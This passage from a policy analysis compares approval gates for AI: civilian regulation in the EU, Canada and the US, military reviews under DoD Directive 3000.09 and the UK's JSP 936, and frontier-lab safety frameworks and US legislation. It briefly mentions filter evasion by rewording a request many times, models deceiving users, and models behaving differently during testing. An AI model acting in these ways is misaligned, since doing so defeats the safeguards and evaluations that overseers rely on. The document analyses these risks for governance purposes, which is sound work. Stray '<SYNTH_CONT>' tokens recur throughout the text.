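|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | In force | In force since April 2025; safeguards due by April 2026 |
| Who sets the risk tier | The provider | The department, through a fixed questionnaire | The agency |
| Who decides whether to proceed | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | No special approval at Levels I and II; the deputy head at III; the Treasury Board at IV | An agency official who accepts the risk |
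| What the public can see | A database entry, except for policing and migration | The completed questionnaire | An inventory entry, and reasons for waivers and downgrades |
| What happens to a system that fails | Regulators can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines | The Treasury Board can take measures against the department | The agency must stop using it, unless it has a waiver |

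Canada publishes the most information. The US inventories are less detailed, and an entry is typically only a single sentence, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* on Schneier on Security. The EU will have the strongest enforcement, since its regulators are outside the company and can impose fines. In the United States, OMB can press an agency to comply, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on it in court.

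Only Canada's Level IV takes the decision away from the department that wants the system, and even there the decision stays inside the government.

### Self-assessment or an outside body

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know the system, including which data they left out and which test results surprised them. An outsider with a few weeks and a stack of documents may never find this out. Self-assessment is also quick, because a company can check each version as it builds it, while an outside body has a queue. The EU's experience supports this. Its assessment system was not ready on time even though it needs notified bodies only for products and some biometric systems. The delay would probably have been longer if every hiring and credit tool had needed one too. Outside assessors also share the weakness of fee-paid ethics boards, since the provider usually chooses and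 pays them.

The argument against self-assessment is that a company or agency can settle each doubtful question in its own favour, and on Canada's questionnaire a few points can change the outcome. Self-assessment is also uneven. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poorly funded agencies, including those whose tools most affect low-income people, may struggle to build the same safeguards as rich ones. Outsiders also cannot check an assessment if the assessor deletes the file, as Customs and Border Protection did with its published safeguards.

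Outside assessment is most useful for deciding which tier a system belongs in. A developer's knowledge helps in testing a system, but it matters less in deciding whether a tool influences who gets a job, and if that decision is wrong, none of the later checks apply. Reviewing classifications also takes much less work than reviewing whole systems. In the United States, it would have meant examining 110 written decisions for 2025, which a small team at OMB could do in a few months. The EU could also review the exemptions that providers register, starting by putting the summary of reasons back on the form.

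Self-assessment is acceptable for most systems if an outsider can repeat the tests and regulators check a random sample. Systems that can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health need testing by an outside body before launch, even if that delays it. Hiring tools fall between these two groups, and New York City already requires independent bias audits for some of them.

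## Approval of military AI before development and fielding

Governments approve their own weapons, without the outside check that some medical devices need. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the US rules for federal agencies exclude national security systems. But international law requires many governments to check a new weapon before they use it, and the United States and the United Kingdom have added their own gates for military AI.

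### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so it covers an early design as well as a finished system bought from abroad.

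Government lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. They also check whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. If a weapon would be lawful against warships far out at sea but unlawful in a city, the lawyers can approve it with limits on where and how forces use it.

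Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon is lawful, but it doesn't name a decision-maker, stop the project during the review or require the state to publish the result, so it is not quite a gate on its own. It becomes one when a state's own rules forbid fielding a weapon without a favourable review. The review also covers law rather than ethics, so a weapon can pass even if a government would be wrong to build it.

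AI makes the legal review of weapons harder. With an ordinary bomb, lawyers assess the bomb itself and leave the choice of targets to commanders. A weapon that picks its own targets makes part of that choice, so lawyers also need to know how reliably it can tell an army truck from a bus. Its reliability depends on terrain, weather and enemy decoys, so good results in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform in a city.

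A single review also goes out of date. Retraining can change which objects a weapon attacks, and a weapon that kept learning in the field would gradually diverge from the version the lawyers reviewed. A state can freeze the software before the review, but then the weapon cannot adapt when the enemy does. Alternatively, it can approve a range of changes in advance, as the AI Act allows for civilian products. That works only if testers can show that the weapon would stay lawful across the whole range, which is very hard for a large neural network.

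### The two reviews under Directive 3000.09

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews, and its rules on autonomous weapons include these reviews in a wider approval process. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

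| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | The system, training and doctrine have demonstrably achieved this |
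| Limits on attacks | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate condition, though testing must cover unintended attacks |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
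| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Each official can stop the weapon by withholding approval, but they all work for the department that wants it. The working group that advises them has only government employees and serving members of the armed forces as members.

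The directive defines fielding as any operational use, including use of a prototype, so a military service cannot avoid the later review by calling a deployed weapon a pilot project.

The conditions are loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for leaving key terms ambiguous. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean approving each shot or only choosing the area in which a weapon searches for targets. The directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, but it gives no number. An under secretary is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Even if the directive set a number, proving that a weapon met it would be expensive. By the rule of three, a limit of 1 wrong target in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 trials without an error, and few programmes could afford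 that many live firings. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation, which is reliable only to the extent that it resembles the battlefield.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes need only testing to check that critical safety features still work. These are good triggers for re-review, but they conflict with the requirement that tests before fielding show engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers who can do that can also change its targets or algorithms in an afternoon, while a new approval needs three of the department's busiest officials, so they will be under pressure to describe each change as minor.

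### What the senior reviews leave out

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, although they still go through ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, by attacking objects (not people) during sudden or massed attacks
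- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

A small change in orders can determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as one. A drone sent to destroy a column that its operator has seen therefore needs no senior review, but the same drone sent to find and destroy any tank of that model does need it. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without the senior approvals. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

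The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out to Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it defends itself against equipment and not people.

Software that recommends targets also does not require the senior reviews, because a person formally makes the selection. An officer who receives dozens of recommendations an hour may approve nearly all of them, which is the same problem that arises with hiring software that ranks 800 applicants. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. The reviews would then cover software that recommends targets, but they could also cover a great deal of ordinary mapping and communications software.

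No part of the Pentagon triggered a full review in the directive's first decade, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted, or the technology may not have been ready. The review requirement may also have discouraged projects before they reached it, since Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department read the policy as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. The department's secrecy makes it hard to choose between these explanations. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the revised process or would do so.

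### Waivers for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver, even though approval requires three officials to agree. An official who failed to persuade the others could therefore ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But the directive doesn't define urgency, put a time limit on the waiver or require a full review once the emergency is over. Waivers in civilian agencies at least need annual renewal and a public summary. Congress has since legislated on notification of the military waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. That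 should help lawmakers, though perhaps not the public, see whether the department uses the waivers only in emergencies.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public one.

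The order does not specify which safeguards to change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command but also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal expected that the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. A Senate panel has approved more detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate draft's path to becoming law as uncertain.

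Annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but a weapon can take many years to develop, so a programme could pass its first review under one set of conditions and face its second under different ones. The department will need to decide whether an early approval remains valid when the conditions change. Applying the newest conditions at fielding would be safer.

### The UK's JSP 936

Britain's ethics gate covers far more than weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to most AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, from target recognition to language models used in human resources. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of AI office assistants.

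A project team must assess the project's ethical risks at the start, and again whenever a material change to its scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. The team considers five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and show that any harm to them is justified. It then rates the risks by their likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

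| Ethical risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the committees for joint requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision to its normal business processes |

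A project with high ethical risk can go to the top of the ministry even if its cost is too low to require that. AI that uses physical force ("kinetic effects") and novel or contentious uses of AI also deserve "special attention", and teams must refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk warrants top-level ownership.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, has no list of banned uses. The ministry accepts that some ideas may be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team can make any given idea acceptable. The ministry judges a system by how it works and how people control it, rather than by its purpose. This avoids crude bans on technology, but it means a board will usually discuss which safeguards to add and seldom whether to build the system at all.

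The strictest rule requires the responsible people to safely halt development or deployment if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a catastrophic risk. They may not resume until they can manage the risk. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must also take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

Other provisions are less strict. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it after assessing and managing the extra risk, which can amount to a waiver. The ministry's cover note also describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

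### Rating the risk that is left over

JSP 936 bases the level of approval on residual risk, so who examines a project depends on a rating that assumes its safeguards will work. If the team overestimates a safeguard, the project may never reach the people most likely to notice the mistake.

Suppose an AI system for identifying enemy vehicles mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one once in every 100 engagements, and an operator must confirm each target. If the operator catches 95% of these mistakes, a civilian vehicle is still targeted in 1 engagement in 2,000. A team might reasonably rate the risk as much lower than it would at 1 in 100, and the approval might then stay inside the Army. But if tired operators under fire catch only half the mistakes, the rate is 1 in 200, ten times the estimate used for the approval.

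During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. People were supervising the Patriots but had very little time to question what the system told them. The US exemption for operator-supervised defences assumes that supervision makes senior review less necessary.

There are still good reasons to use residual risk. The ministry does not explicitly justify the rule where it states it, but it wants scrutiny to be proportionate and warns against duplicating existing processes. Almost any weapon would be rated critical if the assessment ignored all safeguards, because weapons are meant to destroy things. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary would then receive many routine projects and have less time for the dangerous ones. Using residual risk also means assessing the system that forces will use, and it rewards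 teams for making designs safer.

These reasons justify using residual risk to decide whether a project should proceed, but they are less persuasive for using it to decide who reviews the project. Canada's questionnaire also lowers the risk score for safeguards, but by at most 15%, while JSP 936 sets no such limit. A better rule would count a safeguard towards a lower level of approval only after someone outside the project had tested it under realistic conditions. Until then, the level of approval would be based on the project's risk without that safeguard. Routine safeguards with a long record, such as a mechanical lock, would qualify quickly, but an operator with four seconds to check a target would not.

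### How far Britain had got by October 2025

The UK Ministry of Defence assessed its own progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published 11 months after JSP 936. It described implementation as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and the integration of AI governance. Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported not yet using AI.

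All 17 organisations listed in the report, including the three armed services and the nuclear weapons establishment, had nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers set up processes for managing risk, oversee training and submit annual statements of assurance backed by auditable evidence. Their role is "strategic and facilitative", and they are not the gate authority. They do not test or certify systems, provide assurance for individual systems or take direct responsibility for deployment. Most risks are handled locally, and the person responsible for the project escalates the more significant ones.

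The arrangement puts decisions near the people who understand each system, and a single officer could hardly examine every AI project in the Army. But it depends on project leaders reporting risks that could delay their own work. JSP 936 requires them to tell the senior officer about medium- and high-risk projects, which helps only if they have rated the risk correctly. The officers also had limited help, and some relied on technical experts who also had other jobs. The organisations' statements stressed the value of dedicated teams.

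The ministry's positive findings deserve some caution because they summarise what its organisations reported about themselves. One was that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. The ministry's admission that the work was still formative is more convincing because the ministry had little to gain from saying so.

### Urgent need against careful review

A slow ethics gate can lead to deaths. If enemy drones are hitting a base every week, commanders can count the casualties from each month spent reviewing a defence against them. The Ministry of Defence similarly warns that poor assurance can lead forces to use a system too late, or too soon, while it is unsafe. NSPM-11 says that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, and that competitors are already fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

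The case for speed has been strongest in defence against drones. In October 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up counter-drone work, and a spokesperson said the danger was growing too quickly for the Pentagon to tolerate slow procedures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo aimed to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

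Drone defence is a poor argument for weakening Directive 3000.09. A supervised system that shoots down drones attacking a base is already exempt from the senior reviews, so removing the reviews would not speed up its deployment. The exemption less clearly covers systems that defend soldiers on foot, who are not in a fixed installation or a crewed vehicle. If that is causing delay, the Defense Department could extend the exemption to those systems without changing the rules for weapons that search for targets.

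Senator Ruben Gallego argued against haste in a letter to Hegseth a week after the presidential order. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews risk friendly fire and harm to civilians, and that the United States could lose its bases or flight rights in an allied country after an incident there. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. On this argument, testing against enemy interference is part of military effectiveness, and skipping it may leave forces with a weapon that fails when someone tries to fool it.

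Gallego's argument doesn't show that every review is worth its delay. Two months of waiting for a signature protects nobody, and the department could shorten the wait by adding staff or setting deadlines. Realistic tests also take time, but they provide information that a faster signature cannot. The two sides also tend to count different people. The officials who decide can see the soldiers waiting for a new defence, but usually not the civilians whom a faulty weapon might kill.

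Some emergencies will justify a waiver, but a general race with a rival is not one of them. It could last for decades, and treating it as an emergency would justify waiving every review. An urgent waiver should name the threat, the unit and the place, and it should expire after a few months unless the weapon has by then passed the full review. It should still require the legal review and a minimum set of tests, including one of whether operators can switch the weapon off.

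These internal limits matter more under NSPM-11, which tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system the forces depend on. Commanders have good reason to want that guarantee during a battle, but it also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery must persuade the government to stop using the system.

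## Release conditions for the most capable AI models

Like defence ministries, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly approve their own work. No US statute requires them to get permission before releasing a model. They rely on written frameworks that set safeguards for dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

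### How a safety framework works as a gate

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon.

The company then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. Testers may ask it exam questions about laboratory work, have it attack a simulated computer network, or compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. Nobody will run a full trial of making a weapon, so someone has to judge what the partial results imply.

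A model that crosses a threshold can still pass the gate, but it must meet stricter conditions of two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse some requests or by filtering its answers. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. They are essential because anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the deployment safeguards.

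Deployment safeguards have to work against people who keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and an attacker rewords a request 100 times, with each version having an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A filter's score on single requests is therefore a poor measure of the remaining risk, and a company also needs to detect and ban users who make repeated attempts.

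At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company publishes a report, usually called a system card, on or around the release date, so the public sees part of the evidence only after the leaders have decided.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

The other two frameworks compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

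| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of this version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated AI research |
| Main requirement | Regular risk reports that argue how large the risk is and how the company limits it | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical" | Safeguards, and a written case that they are adequate, before release |
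| Outside check | External review of some risk reports | Optional | "Where required or appropriate" |

OpenAI's framework is the closest to a conventional gate. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, the company would have to halt further development until it had determined which safeguards would be adequate. But it can release a "High" model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document commits the company to little.

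The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes this change but finds the new governance section thin. It says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

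All three companies also allow themselves to respond to what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and keep its own protection stronger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they let the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

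### One release: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one concerns help with novel weapons. According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model, Anthropic had already treated that model as reaching the lower threshold, so the main question for biology was whether the new model had reached the higher one.

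Tests before release supply the evidence for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's system card for the previous version, 5.1, describes pre-deployment checks, including evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. For Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic also ran an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse. It found a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, and reasoned that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

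Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, the gate works while models improve gradually but fails when ability jumps suddenly, which is when it is most needed.

The release was a conditional approval in two parts. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This is better than a single decision for all users, because a vaccine laboratory may need answers that a stranger should not get. But it makes the staff who vet applicants part of the gate, and a careless decision by them could undo the work of careful testing. The public version's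 safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to an update that substantially reduced false positives in Fable 5's biology safeguards, so the earlier filters must have blocked a fair number of them.

Every decision in this sequence belonged to Anthropic. It wrote the thresholds, judged the results, chose the safeguards and approved the release.

### Why a voluntary gate binds weakly

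A company that sets its own pass conditions can change them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that unilateral promise. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, on which the company will grade itself.

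Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. First, its models had come close enough to some thresholds that tests could neither confirm nor rule out that they had crossed them. Second, governments had moved slowly, so the company could no longer expect its promises to become rules for everyone. Third, the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help. Most importantly, Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models.

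Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when a developer has something to lose by stopping, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that point approached. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine in February that replacing fixed thresholds with general argument could let danger build up gradually, without any single event raising an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision, and its signers included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

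Anthropic's point about competitors is serious, but it is stronger for training than for release. A company that keeps a dangerous model in-house for three more months falls behind less than one that stops training, and it avoids adding to the dangers the public already faces. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause training and kept a firm rule against releasing a model whose risks it could not control. The measurement problem is also an odd reason to loosen a gate. If tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, the project should bear the burden of proof, as it should for a hiring tool with an uncertain fairness ratio.

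Voluntary restraint has had some effect. In spring 2026 Anthropic considered its first Mythos-class model so disruptive that it gave only a handful of organisations access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. The delay gave defenders time to fix software and the company time to build filters, but no outsider could have extended it.

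Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can improve safety as well as erode it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in that practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to postpone its main product.

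### Duties to disclose and duties to obtain approval

A disclosure law can put pressure on a company by making it publish or report information, but the company can release its model once it has done so. Only an approval law, which makes the company wait for someone else's decision, creates a gate outside the company.

California first considered a bill that came close to an approval law. SB 1047 would have required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits before release, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. It would also have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Companies would have judged that risk first, but a court could have overruled them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill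 singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, relies on disclosure and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
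- publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days
- send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, a protection the California State Senate stressed when promoting the bill. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

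The duty to follow a published framework is the strongest part, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But the company still writes the promise. If a framework requires a pause, a company that ignores the requirement breaks the law. If the company first rewrites the framework and publishes the change with its reasons, it can carry on legally. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less, so the law may make frameworks more honest and also weaker. (Outsiders have proposed ways to check compliance, which the next section takes up.)

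The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks companies to send regulators a safety report before they put a model on the market, but regulators don't have to approve it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the European code.

### The White House Accord and government testing

Federal policy has gone further than California's in some ways, mostly without new legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards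 for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. They can begin by checking each company against its own framework, but that repeats the weakness of SB 53. The companies also hire the auditors, which is the same weakness that fee-paid ethics boards have. The Accord is also voluntary. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory, independent audits against government standards.

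Government institutes test models as well. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Unlike companies, such institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't profit from a launch. But they depend on the companies' cooperation to run these tests, and they can give advice but can't block a release. The results would also be misleading if a model behaved differently during testing.

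The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it belongs to the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A tester that answers to politicians might go easy on a company they favour or find fault with one they dislike. Such bias would do limited damage while the center only advises, but much more if its findings determined who could sell a model.

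The government can already stop a model by other means. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, reports that access to both models ended on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, following an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. An order like this is powerful but works poorly as a gate. This one came after the release and gave the company no published pass conditions to meet beforehand.

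### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

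| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | Approval in advance | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

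MONITOR differs most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. A licensing system keeps the model unreleased, while a power to block lets the company go ahead. US drug law switched to the stricter default in 1962. Licensing is safer if the regulator is slow or short of staff, but it makes the public wait for useful models and gives officials more power over companies. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, a statute could be an improvement even for people who dislike licensing, provided it included published criteria and a right of appeal.

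The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Its requirements for risk management, audits and incident reports varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

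The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the three. It would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would carry civil penalties. It quotes Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, saying that companies should be able to show "they’ve done their homework" before wide use.

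The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, with one version in between, in the five months to 9 November. At that rate, it would release about seven more versions before those measures started. Until then, the government would have no regular inspections to help it decide when to issue an emergency order.

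### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities were growing too fast for safety work to keep up. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

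Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed some of its training, which suggests the company will accept at least some of the disadvantages of going slower.

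A gate before training could prevent dangers that a gate before release would miss, such as the theft of a finished model. But the regulator would have no model to test, and would have to forecast its abilities from the computing power, the methods and the previous model. This is a difficult form of the Collingridge dilemma. A sensible compromise would let training begin and pause it at agreed points to test the unfinished model.

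The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its regulator or shapes the rules to keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A start-up with 50 employees would find embedded evaluators and long risk reports much harder to afford than Anthropic would. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began.

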